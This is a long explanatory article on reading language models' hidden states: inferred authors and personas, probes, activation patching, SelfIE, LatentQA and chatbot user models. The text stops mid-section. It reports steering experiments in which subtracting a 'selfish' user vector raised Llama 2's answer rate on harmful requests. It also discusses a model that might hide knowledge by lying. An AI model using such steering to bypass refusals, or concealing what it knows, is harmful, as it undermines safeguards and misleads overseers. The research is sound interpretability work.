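# Decoding hidden states to find perspectives a language model never voices

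## What does it mean for a language model to hold a perspective it never voices?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is in a given text. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeating that computation, one word or part of a word at a time. Each step produces many intermediate numbers that the user never sees. Since at least 2017, researchers have found information about people in those numbers, such as who probably wrote a text, what a user wants, or how a character in a story feels. Some of this information never appears in the model's writing. Decoding it means putting the numbers into words, or changing them and measuring how the output changes.

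A perspective here means what some writer, user or character knows, wants and would be likely to write. It is unvoiced when the model's hidden states represent it but the text neither states nor shows it.

### From text to hidden states

The pieces of text are tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, which many papers call an activation. Within the layers, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. After the last layer, the network turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats.

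Very little of a language model's internal computation appears in its output. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) works out the scale for Llama 3 70B, an open model with 80 layers. At the 101st token of a text, the model draws on 64,000 separate channels from earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers, and outputs one token.

In one experiment, researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Claude completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The representation of "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. It was in the hidden states while Claude wrote that line, but the word didn't appear in the text until the end. A perspective can also be present in the hidden states without ever appearing in the text.

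### Characters, authors and assistants

Developers train an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. In post-training, developers adjust the network on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant until the Assistant's lines are the kind they prefer.

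Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many personas, and that post-training refines one of them without changing this basic picture. A persona here is a set of traits, beliefs and habits of speech that form a coherent character. On this view, people who chat with an AI assistant are mostly dealing with the refined persona. The three work at Anthropic, credit the idea to earlier writers, and say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

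Their opening example is a short story by a base model. Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president post. David has been quietly pursuing the same post for months, so he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what Linda wants and doesn't know, and what David wants and conceals. It also has to model the story's implicit author, who never appears in the text but shapes all of it, and who has chosen to reveal David's motive to the reader but not to Linda.

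*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a toy encyclopedia to show why a network that only predicts words would infer anything about authors. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believe one set of statements (A), a third believe another set (B), and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article contains ten statements by a single unnamed author. Because the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, an article's first few statements, which reveal the type of author, predict the next statement much better than overall word frequencies do.

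Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without author labels. Using only the hidden state at an article's fifth token, a simple classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state of A-type articles, it generated A-type statements 89% of the time. Andreas also cites an experiment on real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that one of its 4,096 internal numbers tracked whether the reviewer approved of the product. Forcing that number up or down made the generated reviews favourable or hostile.

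The inferred author is the likely writer of a text, according to a model's predictions. In Andreas's experiment, the network as a whole has no consistent opinion about the toy world. It can write like an A-type or a B-type author, depending on its hidden state.

### A calculation with two authors

Suppose a text about a bridge could come from either of two people. Author A is the engineer who built it and author B is a worried inspector. The text so far fits A better, so A has weight 0.7 and B has 0.3. The next words are "The bridge is", and the question is whether "safe" follows. A would write it with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.2. A model that weighs both gives

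P("safe") = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69.

With A as the only candidate the figure would have been 0.9, so B has lowered it by 21 percentage points. Now the software draws a token and "safe" comes up. The word is evidence about the author, and B's new weight is B's share of the total:

0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 0.09.

The text reads "The bridge is safe", exactly what the engineer would have written, and nothing in it hints at an inspector. Yet the inspector, B, made "safe" less likely. Someone who reran the prompt a thousand times would see "safe" about 690 times instead of 900, but a reader with a single copy can't detect the difference. If the draw had gone the other way, B's weight would have jumped to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77, and the rest of the text would probably have sounded like an inspection report.

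In odds, A starts ahead by 7 to 3, and "safe" is 4.5 times as likely from A as from B, so A ends ahead by 10.5 to 1. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that real models behave much like this. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 sample answers from an unusual persona, such as a psychopathic one, while pushing its hidden states towards that persona. In their formula, the sample answers count as evidence and the push changes the starting weights. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. In the bridge example, a push that evened the starting weights to 0.5 each would lower the probability of "safe" to 0.55.

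All this describes behaviour, and a network could output 0.69 without keeping a separate number for B. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks hold such numbers internally. They trained small networks on strings of symbols from artificial sources, so they could calculate what an ideal observer should conclude about the source after every symbol. One source allows 36 different conclusions, many of which give identical odds for the next symbol. If the network kept only those odds, its hidden states would not distinguish between such conclusions. Instead, distances between hidden states closely matched distances between the ideal conclusions (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and poorly matched distances between next-symbol odds (0.31). The equivalent for authors would be two candidates who agree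 on the next word but differ a page later. The team found the full pattern only after combining the hidden states of all layers, so reading a single layer may miss part of it.

Results from ordinary prose are less exact. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had one model write 400,000 short documents while nudging it, token by token, along one of eight hidden directions, which changed about every 20 tokens. A small network then learned from the documents alone. A linear readout of its hidden states correctly identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an observer with complete knowledge of the process.

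*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a chat model's hidden states as a weighted mix of three persona directions. As the prompt adds more first-person statements from one persona, the weight on that persona rises to 0.96 on average. Nobody knows the correct weights for a model trained on the internet, so the model's weights can't be compared with those of an ideal observer.

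### Four things that can go unvoiced

A hidden state may carry perspectives besides the inferred author's, and evidence about one kind of perspective does not automatically apply to the others.

A chat model also forms a picture of its user. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models read conversations and answer multiple-choice questions about the user's education, continent, intent and ten other attributes. The researchers then trained a method to compress the hidden state into 128 numbers, from which a second copy of the model could reproduce the answers without seeing the conversation. Editing those numbers to lower the inferred income shifted travel advice towards cheaper options, and editing them to change the inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same harmful request. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edits flipped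 the intended attribute in 78% of tests, against 13% for a random edit of the same size, but they also flipped the other attributes 37% of the time on average. The aim is to recover who the user is according to the model, right or wrong, so here too there is no outside standard of truth.

A model can also represent the emotions of a character who isn't speaking. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied dialogues in which two speakers feel different emotions. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotion along one set of directions and the other speaker's along a nearly unrelated set. The model uses the same two sets whether the speakers are a user and the Assistant or "Person 1" and "Person 2".

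A character can also affect text the model writes for another speaker. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve a harmless dice problem if a coin lands heads and to plan the poisoning of a city's water if it lands tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model finish it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of the test, the base model typically split about evenly between the two. Claude's completions therefore followed the Assistant's preferences even though it was writing the user's words. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits affect all the model's text or the network has taken on the preferences in some other way.

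Finally, the speaking character may know something and not say it. Marks and colleagues distinguish this from a change of character with a thought experiment. In it, a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who knows the results and lies about it. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, who truthfully doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The user reads the same "I don't know" in both cases, so only the hidden states could tell them apart.

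### Encoded, readable, used

Researchers have three basic tools for such questions. One is the probe, a small classifier trained on labeled hidden states to predict a property, such as "engineer" or "inspector". If it succeeds on new texts, the property can be recovered from the hidden states. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight and add up the results.

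Patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. If the second run's output becomes more like the first's, the copied state influenced it. The second run can use a different version of the first run's prompt, or a prompt that gets the model to describe the inserted state.

Steering adds a fixed direction to the hidden states while the model writes. Researchers usually compute this direction by taking the average hidden state over prompts that show a trait and subtracting the average over prompts that do not. A direction that strengthens a persona or one of its traits is called a persona vector.

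These tools support different claims, and treating those claims as the same causes much confusion. Information is *encoded* if it is in the hidden state, *readable* if some method can extract it, and *used* if the model's output depends on it.

In the bridge example, suppose the hidden state encodes the author in two numbers, each +1 or −1. Equal signs mean the engineer, and opposite signs mean the inspector. Anyone who has both numbers and knows the rule can identify the author, but a linear probe cannot apply that rule and gets at most three of the four combinations right. Encoded information is therefore not always readable with a given method. Now suppose a single number encodes the author, so a probe scores 100%, but the sentence is complete and both authors would type a full stop next. Flipping the number's sign would not change the predicted full stop, so the author is readable but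 unused for this token.

Experiments on real models show the second gap. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises work by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who erased a property from a model's hidden states and measured how much its performance fell. The drop did not correlate with how well a probe could read the property beforehand. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits hidden states into features and compares those a probe relies on with those the output is sensitive to. Removing features that belonged to both groups flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number that only the probe relied on.

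A probe can also recover an answer that the model doesn't write. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a linear readout recovers the answer supported by the evidence much more often than the model's written "Yes" or "No" does. To pass the test, the readout must also reverse when the question reverses the causal direction, and readouts along random directions in the hidden states must score at chance.

A high score can also mislead when a probe detects something other than the property it was trained to find. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character feels, including emotions the character hides. It identified hidden emotions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks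 of its training dialogues.

Steering comes closer to showing that a model uses a direction. When Sofroniew and colleagues added a "blissful" direction while Claude read descriptions of activities, its preference for those activities rose, and adding a "hostile" direction lowered it. This shows that the directions can change the output, but not whether the model was relying on them before anyone added them. A large enough push in any direction also has some effect. In one of Holmov and colleagues' models, random pushes flipped 27% of the answers.

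This caution applies even to the rabbit example. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that readable information about a later event may only be helping the model produce the current word. To show planning, an intervention has to change both the later event and the words that prepare for it.

A readout is any statement or score that such a method produces. It is faithful to the extent that it matches what the hidden state contains and how the model uses that content.

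### Are the characters anything more than text?

Philosophers disagree about what a persona is. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) sets out and opposes Jonathan Birch's argument that the companion in a chat is an illusion. Birch argues that each step of a conversation is processed separately, that consecutive steps may run in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas, and that only the transcript connects them. If a patient saw a new doctor at every visit, nobody would call them the same doctor, even if each had a full record of the earlier visits. The older simulator view reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It holds that the network produces whatever character fits the context, and that these characters are too many and too short-lived to count as individuals.

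Keeling and Street reply that the doctors differ in ways that two copies of one model do not. Their main argument is that a character is a "real pattern", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They argue that we can predict the conversation by crediting the character with beliefs and wishes, but not from any workable description of the hardware. They compare the character to a queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons, whom the players sustain together and who has a different temper from the person playing her. The argument assumes that being predictable in this way is enough for having a mind. Keeling and Street do not defend that assumption in the paper, and a reader who rejects it has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

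Beckmann and Butlin base their argument on what happens inside the network. Attention carries far more information from step to step, including the planned "rabbit", than a transcript does, and some personas rest on identifiable structure. They cite a study in which Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles. In one of those models, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. Birch could reply that the transcript determines nearly everything, given the same network, because when a conversation moves to another server, the new machine usually rebuilds the hidden states from the transcript, as Beckmann and Butlin explain. Beckmann and Butlin count this as reconstruction of the same states, and the dispute is over whether reconstruction preserves an individual.

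Marks and colleagues ask instead where an assistant's goals come from. They describe two extreme views without choosing between them. In the first, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. In the second, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

These positions differ on what a decoded persona would be. Keeling and Street think the character exists between user and model, so the hidden states hold only the model's part of it. Beckmann and Butlin think a persona vector may be part of what makes the character the individual it is. Birch could accept every measurement and treat it as a fact about how a network predicts text.

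## How can a hidden state be patched into a prompt that describes it?

A probe can distinguish an engineer's perspective from an inspector's only if a researcher thought of both in advance and collected labeled examples of each. Descriptive patching requires neither step. It copies a hidden state from the model's processing of one text into its processing of a second prompt, which is worded so that the natural continuation describes what the state holds. The model writes the description itself, without extra training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general procedure.

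### The procedure and its settings

Suppose a model reads "She moved to the United States in 1998," and someone wants to know whether its hidden state at "States" is enough to recover the country's largest city.

1. Run the sentence through the model and save the hidden state at "States" at one layer, say layer 10.
2. Write a second prompt, "The largest city in x", in which "x" is only a placeholder.
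3. Run the second prompt as far as a chosen layer and overwrite the hidden state at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and the model continue the text. "New York City" counts as a correct readout.

Each step involves choices, and a different choice can give a different readout.

| Setting | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | the model whose hidden state someone wants to read | any language model |
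| Source prompt | the text that this model processes | "She moved to the United States in 1998." |
| Source token, i | the position that supplies the state | "States" |
| Source layer, ℓ | the depth that supplies it | 10 |
| Mapping, f | any change to the numbers on the way | none |
| Reader model | the model that runs the second prompt | the same model |
| Target prompt | the second prompt, with a placeholder at position i′ | "The largest city in x" |
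| Target layer, ℓ′ | the depth at which the overwriting happens | 10 |

The overwriting step is h′(i′, ℓ′) ← f(h(i, ℓ)), where h stands for states in the first run and h′ for states in the second. The mapping f matters most when the reader is a different model, because two models do not store information in the same format. In that case, researchers fit f on pairs of states from both models. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the receiving model the "target model", but the table uses "target" for the model under study, following later work such as *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025).

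Only the copied state passes from the source sentence to the second run, so any information from that sentence in the readout must have come through that state. But the layers after the overwrite can add knowledge of their own. For example, the state at "States" might encode only "the United States", and those layers might add New York. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded from the state with the help of the later layers, not that the state stores all of it.

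### The logit lens as a special case

An older method, the logit lens, turns out to be one setting of this procedure. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and applies the network's last step to it immediately, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

p = softmax(W h).

Here W is the matrix that converts a final hidden state into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Applying both to a hidden state is the same as patching that state, unchanged, into the last layer of the same model. The target prompt then has no effect, because no layers remain in which attention could carry information from the prompt to the inserted state.

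The logit lens assumes that a half-processed state is already in the format the last step takes as input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this the lens's critical limitation. A variant, the tuned lens, corrects for it with a fitted mapping at each layer. Both lenses produce only candidate next tokens. In the bridge example, the logit lens could show "safe" gaining probability from layer to layer, but it would reveal the inspector only if "inspector" were itself a plausible next word. Patching the state into an earlier layer, next to a question, leaves the network enough layers to turn the state into a description.

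### SelfIE

At about the same time, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) introduced *SelfIE*, a more specific method for chat models. Because a chat model can summarise any message a user sends, *SelfIE* replaces the message with a hidden state. The user's turn contains only a placeholder, repeated five times, and the model continues a reply that already begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The hidden state can come from any layer, but it always overwrites all five placeholders at an early layer, such as layer 3 of the 80 in LLaMA-2-70B-Chat.

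In Patchscopes terms, this is one configuration with no mapping and a single model. What SelfIE adds is a check on each word of the description. If a readout is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the state may have contained only "Mount Everest", with the rest following because such sentences usually go on that way. Chen and colleagues compute a relevancy score for each word:

relevancy = P(word, with the state inserted) − P(word, without it),

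with the earlier words of the readout held fixed in both cases. A score near zero means that the prompt and the preceding words would have produced the word anyway.

### Reading a narrator the text never describes

Consider this passage:

"I counted the pills into the tray, Monday to Sunday, and wrote the total on the chart. Mr Hale asked if it was still raining. I told him it was."

The passage doesn't describe its narrator. To find out how a 40-layer chat model represents this person, we can save the layer-13 hidden state at the last full stop, where attention can draw on the whole passage. We can then insert that state at layer 3 of another prompt, which has five placeholders in the user's turn and a reply that begins "The person telling this story is".

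Suppose the continuation is "a nurse who is kind and patient", where "nurse" has probability 0.40 with the state inserted and 0.02 without it, and "patient" has 0.30 with it and 0.29 without. The relevancy scores are 0.38 and 0.01, so "nurse" depends on the state and "patient" follows from the words before it. The high score for "nurse" doesn't show that the state contained "nurse". The state may have contained only pills, a chart and a polite older man, from which the reader's later layers inferred the profession. Someone who had only read the passage would guess the same, so Li and colleagues compared readouts of this kind with answers from a model that saw only the text.

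If the answer is "an old man who asks about the weather", the reader has described Mr Hale, so the state evidently carries some information about a character in the scene. A model can represent the current speaker and another person at once, as Sofroniew and colleagues found for emotions, and the target prompt can't specify which of them to describe when both are in the same hidden state.

The description "a friendly person who likes to help" fits almost any narrator. Patching states from a dozen unrelated passages into the same prompt would show whether the phrase comes from the prompt. If the reply is about "a variable called x", the method has failed, and the state may still have a narrator.

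The most interesting answer would be "someone who is slowly poisoning him". This could reflect an unvoiced perspective, with the model giving some weight to the author of a crime story, as it did to the inspector, even though the text so far fits an ordinary day of care. The answer might also be a confabulation, a fluent and specific claim that the hidden state does not support. Repeating the readout can't distinguish the two, because the reader may mention poison whenever a state involves pills and an old man. Evidence has to come from the target model's own behaviour. If Mr Hale dies of an overdose in 8% of its continuations, and altering the part of the state behind this readout cuts that to 1%, the model was using something close to what the readout described.

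### What the 2024 experiments found

The first tests of descriptive patching were about words and facts, in models that are now several generations old. In one test, the reader had to repeat a token. The target prompt was a list of pairs such as "cat → cat; hello → hello; ?", with the state inserted at the question mark, and the aim was to recover the token that the target model was about to predict. This method did better than both lenses from layer 10 upward in all four models tested.

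Another test compared patching with trained probes on twelve kinds of fact in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Patching did better on six, about equally well on five and worse on one. For a country's currency, patching scored 51% and the probe scored 18%. The probes had little training data, with fewer than 40 examples in half of the tasks, and the scoring rule for patching was generous, as discussed below.

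The result closest to reading a perspective showed how a model identifies the person a name refers to. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the hidden state of the last token in "Diana, Princess of Wales" at successive layers of Vicuna 13B and inserted it into a prompt that listed names with short descriptions. At layers 1 and 2, the readout described a country in the United Kingdom, and at layer 5, a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales. It didn't describe Diana herself until layer 6. A readout can therefore describe one layer accurately and still differ from the interpretation the model reaches in later layers.

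Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on descriptions of a text-based game, asking which of two conditions an object was in. The readouts were right 60–80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for random guessing. They did about as well as a probe trained on 100 examples. Other readouts bear more directly on unvoiced perspectives. When LLaMA answered a trolley problem with only the word "Yes", the readout suggested that the model was going along with majority opinion. In a social scene, the readouts described people's intentions. Each is a single example, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the described reasons produced the answers.

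### How a model's picture of the user changes what it will answer

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used patching to study a perspective that a chat model seldom voices, its impression of the user. They wanted to know if this impression affects whether Llama 2 13B chat answers harmful requests, and if patching could explain why.

To represent a kind of user, such as a selfish one, the researchers had another model write about 100 first-person statements and turn each into a yes-or-no question about the user, for example "Do I look for evidence to support my beliefs?" They ran each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", then averaged the differences between the two hidden states to get a persona vector. They added or subtracted this vector at every position of a request, usually at layer 13, where the effect was largest. For comparison, they also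 placed the statements in front of the request as ordinary text.

The test set contained 100 requests from a standard collection of harmful prompts, reworded to be less blatant. With no intervention, the model answered or began to answer 39% of them.

| User persona | Statements in the prompt | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 27% | 23% | 53% |
| Unlawful | 13% | 32% | 48% |
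| Close-minded | 28% | 31% | 48% |
| Curious | 46% | 39% | 34% |
| Altruistic | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Prefers coffee to tea (control) | 42% | 45% | 40% |

Subtracting "selfish" raised the answer rate the most, by about 35% relative to the baseline. Subtracting a vector for refusal itself had a smaller effect, raising the rate only to 42%. Claims of good character in the prompt did little, and the researchers suspect that self-praise makes the model treat users as less trustworthy. The vectors mostly didn't affect responses to harmless requests, whereas the written statements made the model refuse those too.

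The smaller differences in the table mean little. The coffee vector, which should have no effect, raised the rate by six points, and with 100 requests that could be chance. Human raters agreed with one another only moderately, and the language model that scored the replies agreed with them almost as well. A preliminary run on Gemma 7B, which counted a success if steering at any layer worked, gives weaker support. Adding or subtracting "selfish" made almost no difference there (59% and 61%), while the coffee vector moved the rate from 58% to 78%.

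To check that the vectors concern the user, the team had the model complete a sentence on whether it is true that "you", the user, show the trait. Adding a vector generally raised the odds of "true", and subtracting it lowered them. The team also found that material a model refuses to write can persist in its earlier layers.

The researchers followed SelfIE's layout for the patching. They started from the neutral words "They are likely to", added or subtracted a persona vector at layer 13, and patched the last token's state into a prompt whose reply began "Sure, I will repeat what they are likely to do:". When "selfish" was added, the readout described people trying to sell something or asking for personal information, while subtracting it gave people who asked for permission first. The researchers then repeated this with the harmful requests and asked for the motivation behind each. With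 "selfish" subtracted, the readouts gave innocent motives. They described a request for misinformation as a thought experiment to encourage critical thinking, and attributed a request about imitating well-known brands to someone who wanted to avoid plagiarism.

To put a number on this, the researchers ended the prompt with "The user's motives for asking this question are" and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad":

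(P(good) − P(bad)) / (P(good) + P(bad)),

minus the same quantity without steering. If "good" had probability 0.03 and "bad" 0.01, the first part would be 0.5. The score came out higher with "selfish" subtracted than with it added. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that the steered model reads dangerous requests more charitably, and that this may help to explain why it answers them.

The steering results show that this direction can change what the model does, but the patching results are weaker evidence for the proposed reason. In the open-ended tests, the team added the vector at layer 13 and copied the state from the same layer, so the target model had no layers in between to process the vector. The reader received the original state plus the vector, and may have described only the vector. With the altruistic persona, adding and subtracting the vector produced the same contrast between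 considerate and shady people in the readouts, but the model answered 38% of the requests in both cases. This suggests that the description of the user can change completely even when the behaviour it is supposed to explain does not.

Some of the full readouts also fit their label poorly. The people who ask for permission also describe their own capabilities and offer to schedule appointments, which sounds more like a software assistant than an unselfish user. For the question about brands, adding "selfish" made the reader refuse instead of describing the request, and the refusal mentioned hate speech, which had nothing to do with the question.

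### Where the untrained method breaks down

The reader model was not trained on inputs like this. Layer 4 normally receives what layer 3 produced from the same text, but in SelfIE it receives five copies of a state from much deeper in the network. Chen and colleagues expected this to work because every layer adds to the same running list of numbers, so different layers should share a format to some extent. Barez and colleagues warn that an inserted state can still push the model outside the range it was trained on, and that some of the original information may then be distorted or lost. This damage can be hard to notice because the output stays fluent.

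Patching in a persona vector also requires choosing how strongly to insert it, because the vector is a direction with no natural length. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked a model "What does X mean?" after replacing X with such a direction multiplied by a chosen scale. According to Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, the scale that works differs from one vector to the next, often within a narrow range.

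Pepper and colleagues took vectors from Llama-3.1-8B that represented Wikipedia topics and gave untrained SelfIE six attempts to describe each one, using different scales. The best of the six descriptions matched the right topic 1.3% of the time. Training only the mapping f, with the language model unchanged, raised this to 93.7%. The vectors already contained the topic, so a poor description from the untrained method is not evidence that a perspective is missing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) likewise reports that a small amount of fine-tuning works clearly better than untrained self-description.

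Results also depend on which layers the state is taken from and inserted into. At late source layers, states have shifted towards predicting the next token, and other information is harder to extract. At late target layers, the placeholder interferes with the readout. If the state is overwritten at layer 7, the layers below still hold a state for the letter "x", which can influence every later word of the readout through attention. Vicuna's readouts for "Paris Hilton" went from a kind of pasta to the hotel chain to the socialite over layers 1 to 6, then described a placeholder for a variable from layer 7 onward. Inserting the state early avoids most of this interference. *Who's asking?* gives the target layer as 13 in its methods section and 3 in its results section, a discrepancy that matters for replication.

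The prompt's wording partly determines the answer. "The person telling this story is" will produce a description of a person whether or not the hidden state represents one, and "I'll explain the motivation for the request" will produce a motive. Smaller models may not answer the question at all. In the game experiment, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA chose neither of the two options in 27% of readouts, compared with 4% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

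Finally, the usual scoring rule flatters the method. In the test on facts, Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted each state at every target layer in turn and counted a success if any of the resulting texts contained the answer. Suppose a reader with 32 layers has a 2% chance of hitting the answer by luck at each one. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one hit would be

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48.

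Neighbouring layers tend to give similar texts, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. The rule was looser still in a test of two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic. A question counted as correct if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer, which allowed up to 1,600 attempts in a 40-layer model. Patching scored 50% on 46 questions, compared with 20% when the model answered once without patching.

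Li and colleagues used the any-layer rule with Llama-3.1-8B and averaged over source layers 1 to 15. Patching produced the correct sport for an athlete 73% of the time and the correct currency for a country 31% of the time. With one source layer and one target layer, these rates were 22% and 9%. The choice of source layer also changed, so the scoring rule may explain only part of the drop.

When a text doesn't describe its narrator, there is no correct description to check the readouts against. An analyst who tries forty target layers gets forty descriptions of the person counting pills, and if one of them mentions poison, that one is the most likely to be published. Choosing the prompt, layers and scale before seeing any readouts, and then publishing every readout, would prevent this selective reporting.

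## How are models trained to answer questions about hidden states?

Patching is sensitive to the prompt, the layer and the scale, partly because the reader model isn't trained to take hidden states as input. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) added that training by pairing hidden states with questions and correct answers, then adjusting a reader until it gave those answers. They call the task LatentQA.

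### One training example

The hard part is getting correct answers, because nobody can look at several thousand numbers and write down what they mean. LatentQA gets around this by controlling what the target model reads. A typical example works like this:

1. A control prompt gives the target model a persona, such as "Answer as a pirate would."
2. A user's message follows that has nothing to do with pirates, such as "What should I cook tonight?"
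3. The target model processes both, and the researchers record its hidden states at the tokens of the user's message.
4. Another language model writes a question about the assistant's style and the answer, "It talks like a pirate."
5. The recorded states go into placeholder tokens in the reader's prompt, with the question after them, and training makes the answer more probable.

At step 3, the recorded tokens don't mention a pirate and the assistant hasn't replied yet, so the reader can only use information that attention carried over from the instruction. Other examples record the control prompt itself or include the assistant's reply. These are easier because the reader can do well just by recovering the word "pirate".

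Training minimises the loss

L = −log P(answer | hidden states, question).

Suppose the answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. Then P is 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, P rises to 0.72 and the loss falls to 0.33. The reader usually starts as a copy of the target model, and training changes only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, a typical adapter has about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the table's 16.8 million.

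This training solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but Barez and colleagues caution that what the reader learns may not carry over to other kinds of hidden state. The training answers also describe the instruction, which the target model may have ignored or kept no trace of at the recorded tokens. In either case, the reader still learns to answer "pirate", which trains it to confabulate.

### Reading a chatbot's picture of its user

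Before researchers trained models to answer questions about hidden states, they were already using probes to read what chatbots had inferred about their users. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this with linear probes on Llama 2 13B chat. They had language models invent thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or social status. They then added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, to each conversation and trained probes to predict the attribute from the last token's hidden state. The best probes were right 94–98% of the time on invented conversations held back from training.

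A dashboard next to the chat window showed the four readings as the conversation went on. Users could also fix a value, which steered the hidden states toward it. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the user's status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six turns, its readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man who had not mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard correctly showed that the model had classified him as a woman.

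The model may also have no internal picture of the user at all. In a talk, Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, gave the example "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe classifies this user as wealthy, but it may only be detecting words associated with wealth.

The research organisation Transluce trained a model to read a target model's representation of the user from its hidden states. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, start from what they call a revealed belief. They ask the target model where the user can renew a driving licence, rather than where the user is from. If it names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan.

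Their training data covers 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 values. In one example, the system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. A second language model classifies which exercise habit the reply reflects. The example is kept only if the reply reflects the intended value, and does so more strongly than a reply written without the system prompt. The second condition helps filter out replies that only reflect the model's defaults, such as the assumption that users live in the United States. For Llama-3.1-8B, 78,964 of 399,232 candidates passed, about one in five. The recorded states come only from the user's message, as in the pirate example, but the answers now describe the target model's behavior.

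On real conversations, the reader identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, better than a probe trained on users' actual genders. For Llama-3.1-70B, the reader scored 47%, compared with 26% for an open question and 6% for a multiple-choice one. If about half the users were men, always answering "male" would score about as well as the reader, so the result mostly shows how badly direct questions about gender work with that model. For less sensitive attributes, direct multiple-choice questions often did well.

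The 73% applies only to gender in the smaller model, because revealed beliefs were hard to measure in real conversations. When the researchers asked for a story about the user, the main character was nearly always a woman, whoever the user was. The only requests that gave usable results were for a Wikipedia-style information box and an obituary.

### Does the target model use what the reader finds?

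Choi and colleagues tested this by editing hidden states in two ways. In one, they adjusted the states at the user's message in 20 small steps until the reader's answer changed, for instance from Switzerland to Lebanon. They then put the edited states back into the target model and observed its behaviour.

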